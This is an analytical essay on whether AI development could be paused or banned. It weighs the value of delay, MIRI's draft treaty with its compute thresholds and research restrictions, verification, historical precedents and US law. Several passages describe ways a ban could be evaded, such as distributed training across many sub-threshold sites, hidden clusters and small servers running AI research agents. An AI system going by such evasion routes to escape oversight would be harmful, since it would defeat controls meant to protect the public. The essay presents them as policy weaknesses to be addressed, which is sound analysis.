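Adam Scholl started an argument about this on LessWrong in 2026 with a short post saying that it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. He argued that today's methods are so wasteful that governments could still seriously slow AI by banning AI data centres or powerful chips, which might buy years, perhaps decades. But he expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually unless governments adopted much more invasive controls, so people would still have to work out how to make it safe.

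Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that "eventually" could mean more than a hundred years. Laptops become dangerous only if chips and algorithms keep improving, and governments could stop both long before that point. He was about 85% confident that curbing large industrial investment would be enough, because he didn't think independent researchers would get there soon.

Nick Tarleton thought it more likely than Habryka did that purely theoretical work could uncover a much more efficient kind of AI, of the kind Byrnes predicts. Limits on investment would do little to stop such work. Tarleton also noticed that the others were discussing different claims. Byrnes seemed to expect that one computer would be enough once somebody had found the method through more expensive experiments, and Habryka assumed the same, but Scholl predicted that one computer would be enough without those experiments.

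If the discovery that would make dangerous AI possible on a laptop requires a large cluster, then controlling large clusters also protects against that danger. Otherwise, the controls only delay it until someone has the idea.

The delay model can put rough numbers on the rest of the disagreement. Another commenter guessed that a powerful future laptop might manage 10¹⁵ operations a second and the largest future cluster 10²³, which is a hundred million times as many. If algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, they would close that gap in about 17 years. At a tenth of that pace, they would take about 170. Scholl's "perhaps decades" and Habryka's century are therefore compatible with the same starting point, and much of the difference between them depends on how far a ban would slow research. Because the model assumes a smooth trend, it can't be used to assess Tarleton's worry about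 a sudden change of method.

### What a year or two is worth

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace its progress to gain "an extra year or two". In the simple model, the industry could gain that much time without anyone stopping. If compute and algorithms both advanced at half their usual speed, the dangerous level would arrive in 3.4 years instead of 1.7.

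How much that is worth depends on what people would do with the time. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity can't solve the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want) at its present level of ability. They would use a halt to develop ways of making people smarter, and have the smarter people solve it. Carlsmith expects any version of this plan that relies on biological brains to take more than a decade, so an extra year would be useful mainly as the start of a much longer halt.

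Carlsmith's plan needs less time. He wants AI systems to do most of the alignment research, and they could get a lot done in a few years. He expects the first years of a delay to be the most valuable because researchers would tackle the easiest problems first. He also thinks a few years is about as long as a group of countries could count on a delay lasting, because work on algorithms is so hard to monitor.

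Waiting has a cost as well, because people die of other causes in the meantime and safe superintelligence might have saved them. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is p, a year's delay lowers it by d, and the chance of dying from something else during that year is h. The delay improves the odds of reaching a good outcome if

(1 − h)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p

which simplifies to d > h(1 − p)/(1 − h). With p at 20%, the answer depends heavily on whose risk is in the formula:

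| Whose survival | Yearly risk while waiting | Fall in AI risk needed per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's, on Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
| An average person's, on Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 0.6 points |
| An average person's, on Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 2.1 points |
| A very old person's | 10% | 8.9 points |

The first two rows fit Carlsmith's conclusion that delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points a year, which he thinks would be quite easy for at least a few years. Carlsmith attributes the third figure to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today and concluded that they should want a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high and considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission. The last row is an illustration, but it shows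 why an 85-year-old and a newborn could reasonably disagree about a pause even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

The formula favors AI because it assumes that a safe superintelligence would end all these other risks at once. But it may understate the danger of waiting. The blogger Scott Alexander has estimated an over 50% chance that a world without AI ends up dead or in steep decline within a century. That is about 0.7% a year, seven times Carlsmith's figure for human extinction and similar disasters. Alexander still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

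The case for delay depends on d, which nobody has measured. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, thought that safety researchers learn mostly by working with the newest models and would make poor progress without them. If she is right, a ban broad enough to stop all new training might bring several years of delay in which the risk hardly fell. A ban that allowed some training for safety research would lessen this problem, but it would also preserve some of the skills and ideas it was meant to hold back.

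A country also has to consider whether its rivals will wait. Carlsmith gives an example in which extinction is 50% likely if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if a rival does, and 10% likely if both go slowly. A country then has a reason to race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 points of extinction risk, which few governments should accept in order to win. A country that slows down alone gets much less from the delay than two that slow down together, and it may lose its lead to a government it has good reason to fear. Carlsmith thinks some safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss that danger.

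Belrose also worried that the global government needed to enforce a ban would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, another critic, argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. Both objections are much stronger against a permanent ban than against the year or two that Amodei wants. Barnett allowed that existing institutions might hold AI back for about 50 years by adding one regulation after another.

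## Could AI research be suppressed in practice?

A ban needs a definition of the forbidden research and a way to catch people who do it. The most detailed attempt at both is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Four researchers at MIRI, a non-profit that favours an international halt, wrote it so that a text would be ready if political opinion changes. They don't expect governments to adopt it soon.

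### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the run. Larger runs would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on the later stages of training. The 10²⁴ limit is close to the compute used to train the largest Olmo 3 model, and about a five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest recent runs. Companies could keep serving the models they already had, but they couldn't train new ones at the frontier.

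Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. That limit fits the limits on training quite well. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP. To reach the upper limit they would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) = 2.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or 6.6 years

The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence materially closer or makes cheating harder to detect. The draft lists better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training one model across scattered sites, better AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Officials would classify this research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or banned. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on a particular application, such as medical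 diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

A broader version of *Article VIII*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, even one that only makes them cheaper to run, as well as every approach to AI other than machine learning. An engineer who made an existing chatbot respond faster could be doing restricted research under this version, whereas under the November draft that would depend on whether the work was a real step towards superintelligence.

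### Why limit both research and chips?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better methods would gradually make the limits on chips useless. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, then after two years an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could match one of today's 10²⁴-FLOP training runs in about nine months. After three years, it could do so in three months. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

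They also share Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of a single breakthrough, whether in today's methods or in a completely different kind of AI. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Limits on chips alone would probably not stop the research, because many innovations can be developed with few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) looked at 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing the experiments in each original paper took. Around half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer, which is half the size of cluster that the treaty would leave alone. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in a day and a half.

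These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much computing the research used. The computing used in such experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A limit on chips might therefore slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. But Barnett points out that people with fewer chips would look for ideas that need fewer.

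*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also casts doubt on relying on chip controls alone. It compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama model that took 31 million hours on better chips and performed no better. It concludes that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop progress. That is probably right, but chip controls can still hurt a developer badly. The paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

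### Catching people who break the rules

The draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside companies, and rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures and ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. The US securities regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other measures on the list look weaker. Scher includes lie detectors but notes that scientists haven't established that they work for screening. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries a right to short-notice inspections much like those in the draft, but no country has ever used it.

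A more promising measure is to review the code of every training run on a monitored cluster. A hidden group might discover a better method on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to train a powerful model. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in the code would know that somebody had been doing banned research. Code review wouldn't work if the new method was so efficient that the group didn't need a large cluster, or if a government had hidden a large cluster from inspectors.

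Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, called the verification of a research ban one of the plan's weak points. Part of the plan's appeal is that there may not be many people to watch. Scher and colleagues put the number with the relevant skills at thousands or tens of thousands. They began with the people credited on six models:

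| Model | People credited |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | 559 |
| GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | 168 |
| **Total** | **2,708** |

They raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish such lists, including Anthropic and xAI. They also quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and at least several million have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

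The low figures include only people who already do this work. For a ban meant to last decades, the number who could learn it matters more. If a well-funded group can train newcomers in a year or so, as the middle estimate for Case B assumes, a list of 5,000 names would soon be out of date. The list would still be useful at first, because a government that wanted a secret project to make fast progress would try to recruit people on it, and their colleagues might notice them leaving. Other governments could also pay them to do something else, as the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did with Soviet weapons scientists.

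Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The loss of labour alone would then slow research by a factor of 1.3 to 8, according to the power law implied by Forethought's interviews. Even a ban that deterred nine in ten researchers might therefore allow a good deal of progress.

### Drawing the line

Scher's catalogue doesn't settle which research to ban, and the draft leaves that decision to a committee. The committee would have trouble judging even the most famous paper in the field. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. The draft exempts specific applications, and translation is one, so the paper might have been legal even though it led to nearly every frontier model since.

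One suggested test would ban any system that works well when somebody copies it into an unrelated field. The transformer would have failed this test only after people had copied it, when the method was already public. A committee could require researchers to submit plans in advance, but its members would have to predict what an idea might be good for. They would stop a lot of harmless work if they banned everything that might turn out to be general, and a ban on only the obviously dangerous ideas would miss the next method like the transformer.

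Safety research makes the line even harder to draw. Researchers concerned with AI safety did much of the early work on training models with human preferences, which helped turn language models into commercial products. A committee might have classed that work as safety research, capabilities research, or both. The treaty would let officials approve some training for safety purposes. Researchers could also keep studying existing models, which would address part of Belrose's worry that they learn little without access to new models. But they would need permission for fairly modest projects. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, twice the level at which monitoring would start.

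The same committee would have a great deal of power over people's careers, and it would answer to Washington and Beijing. Each government would have a veto on the council that runs the treaty and would receive all the inspection data unfiltered. The treaty would let countries punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks. The paper suggests in a footnote that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

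Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this machinery, but reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. They propose narrow powers, shared control and transparency to limit abuse. Their comparison assumes that a company could build a superintelligence that obeys it, but elsewhere they argue that nobody knows how to do that. Readers who think superintelligence is decades away will also be unpersuaded, because they see the monitoring as the more immediate danger.

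### Earlier limits on research

Governments and scientists have restricted research before, with mixed results:

| Restriction | What it covered | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British secrecy about public-key cryptography | a discovery by government mathematicians | about 4 years before outsiders matched it | American academics found the same method |
| American export controls on cryptography | software and technical information | 1950s to 2000 | held back exports, but failed to stop publication |
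| Atomic Energy Act | information about nuclear weapons | since 1946 | slowed the spread of designs; control of materials did much of the work |
| Recombinant DNA pause | certain gene-splicing experiments | 1974 to 1975 | scientists largely complied, then agreed safety rules |
| H5N1 pause | experiments to make bird flu spread more easily | 2012 to 2013 | researchers complied, but the disputed results still came out |
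| Biological Weapons Convention | developing, making and storing biological weapons | since 1975 | the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years |

The cryptography cases look most like AI, because an encryption method is also software that anyone can copy. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ's staff kept the method secret until 1997, but that didn't stop three researchers at MIT, who didn't know about Cocks's work, from developing essentially the same method in 1977 and publishing it the following year.

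The American government also tried to control outsiders. For most of the Cold War it classed encryption as a weapon for export purposes, but researchers at American universities still published the main ideas. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. By then banks and software companies also needed strong encryption, and American firms complained that they had to sell weaker products overseas. The government removed most of the controls in 2000. The commercial pressure to continue AI research would be much greater. Scher put Nvidia's value at $4 trillion in 2025.

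Nuclear secrecy has lasted longer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 automatically restricted "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", even if a private citizen produced it, and lawyers call such information "born secret". The Soviet Union got much of what it wanted through spies, and three young physicists later designed a plausible bomb from library books. Most countries still have no bomb, partly because of treaties and alliances and partly because uranium and plutonium are hard to make and fairly easy for inspectors to track. The secrecy rules would probably have failed long ago if building a bomb had required only a design and a desktop computer.

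Scientists have voluntarily paused research when the pause was short and it was clear which experiments it covered. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, which still prohibited the most dangerous experiments. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on making the H5N1 virus more transmissible, and extended it to a year. But two teams had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, and journals published their results during the pause.

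An American pause on similar work from 2014 to 2017 applied only to government funding, as Scher points out. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so cutting off public grants would have little direct effect on it. The voluntary pauses are also poor precedents for a halt that could last decades. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 expected to resume it, and most soon did.

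The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for enforcing a research ban. After the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, it built a network of laboratories and factories, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the senior scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

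Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret AI project. The case of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, suggests that this might take more than a decade. But Biopreparat may have been harder to detect, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and a germ laboratory needs less electricity than a large AI project would. Pasechnik's defection from Biopreparat supports Scher's decision to put whistleblowers first.

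### What the law allows now

American courts have never settled whether the government may ban AI research. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information. In the 1990s a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. He won in two courts, but the appeals court withdrew its decision in order to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Scher concludes that neither case is binding precedent.

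The better precedent is probably *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said judges should consider what the code can do, and it left room for restrictions on national security grounds. An American law against publishing AI methods would therefore face a serious challenge. A law against running large experiments would probably be safer, because it would regulate what people do with chips rather than what they write. China's government would face no comparable obstacle in court, so a treaty could restrict speech much more in China than in the United States.

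No major AI law in force in December 2026 appears to forbid research on the grounds that it would make models more capable. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them continue their research. China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't apply to systems that developers don't offer to the public.

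American export controls come closer to suppressing research. They limit who may receive certain technology for making advanced chips, and an engineer can break them by sharing it with a foreign colleague, even inside the United States. Published research is generally exempt. The government can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and Scher and colleagues report hundreds of such orders on cryptography over the decades. A few AI inventions could be under similar orders without the public knowing, but that would be very different from a ban on AI research.

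### Knowledge and chips as points of control

Chips are much easier to control than knowledge:

| | AI chips | Research knowledge | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | large sites need as much power as a town | few physical traces | almost none until someone runs them |
| Who holds it | a few makers, many buyers | thousands of specialists, millions who could learn | a few companies, or anyone if the weights are open |
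| Time to copy | over a decade for the supply chain | seconds for a paper, months or years for the skill | hours |
| Time to recover after a loss | over a decade if the factories are gone | 10 months to 5 years, by the middle estimates | none while a copy survives |

According to Scher, one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them is hard to hide. He thinks perhaps three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, though he calls this speculative. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so if inspectors controlled all new production, a hidden stockpile would slowly lose its value, whereas a hidden idea stays useful for as long as someone remembers it.

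*The Closing Window* rates advances in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and tampering with monitoring equipment as reversible. It also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. A long public negotiation could therefore weaken the resulting treaty.

Small clusters are another weakness. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a machine-learning conference describes a simulation by Robi Rahman of training one model across many sites, each too small to require monitoring. With less than $4 billion of hardware, the sites could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's upper limit. At $500,000 per 16-chip cluster, that would be about 8,000 sites. A government might manage it, but it would have to obtain the chips and keep thousands of people quiet.

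Home computers can already run fairly recent models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run open models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarised the lag as "within a year". The practical lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

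Running a model takes far less compute than training one. A gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed would need about 500 years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if methods kept improving by a factor of 3 a year, after six years the same card could train an equally good model in about nine months. At a factor of 10 a year, this would take only three years of progress. Even a moderately effective research ban would delay it considerably.

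AI systems that can do research weaken controls on both people and chips. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The four-chip server described earlier handled 64 requests at once with the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model. Such a server would fall below the treaty's monitoring limit, and each request could come from a separate AI agent. If each agent were as capable as a competent researcher, one hidden server could do the work of a laboratory.

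The AI agents of 2026 still need people to choose the experiments, but they could reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Rethink Priorities thought that four people with some experience and a $10 million computing budget could copy GPT-3. With agents writing the code, a team of about that size might attempt something harder, and it would be much easier to hide than the staff of an AI company.

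Scher suggests preventing such agents from becoming good enough, for example by limiting code to 5% of a model's training text and capping its score on tests of AI research. Inspectors could also restrict monitored chips to a list of approved models. Agents might also help inspectors by searching large amounts of code for signs of banned methods. Monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal objections than monitoring a person. None of these measures would recall the capable open-weight models people have already downloaded. Even a company that kept its best model private couldn't prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. If governments wait until agents can do the whole job, they will have to monitor almost every server that could run one.
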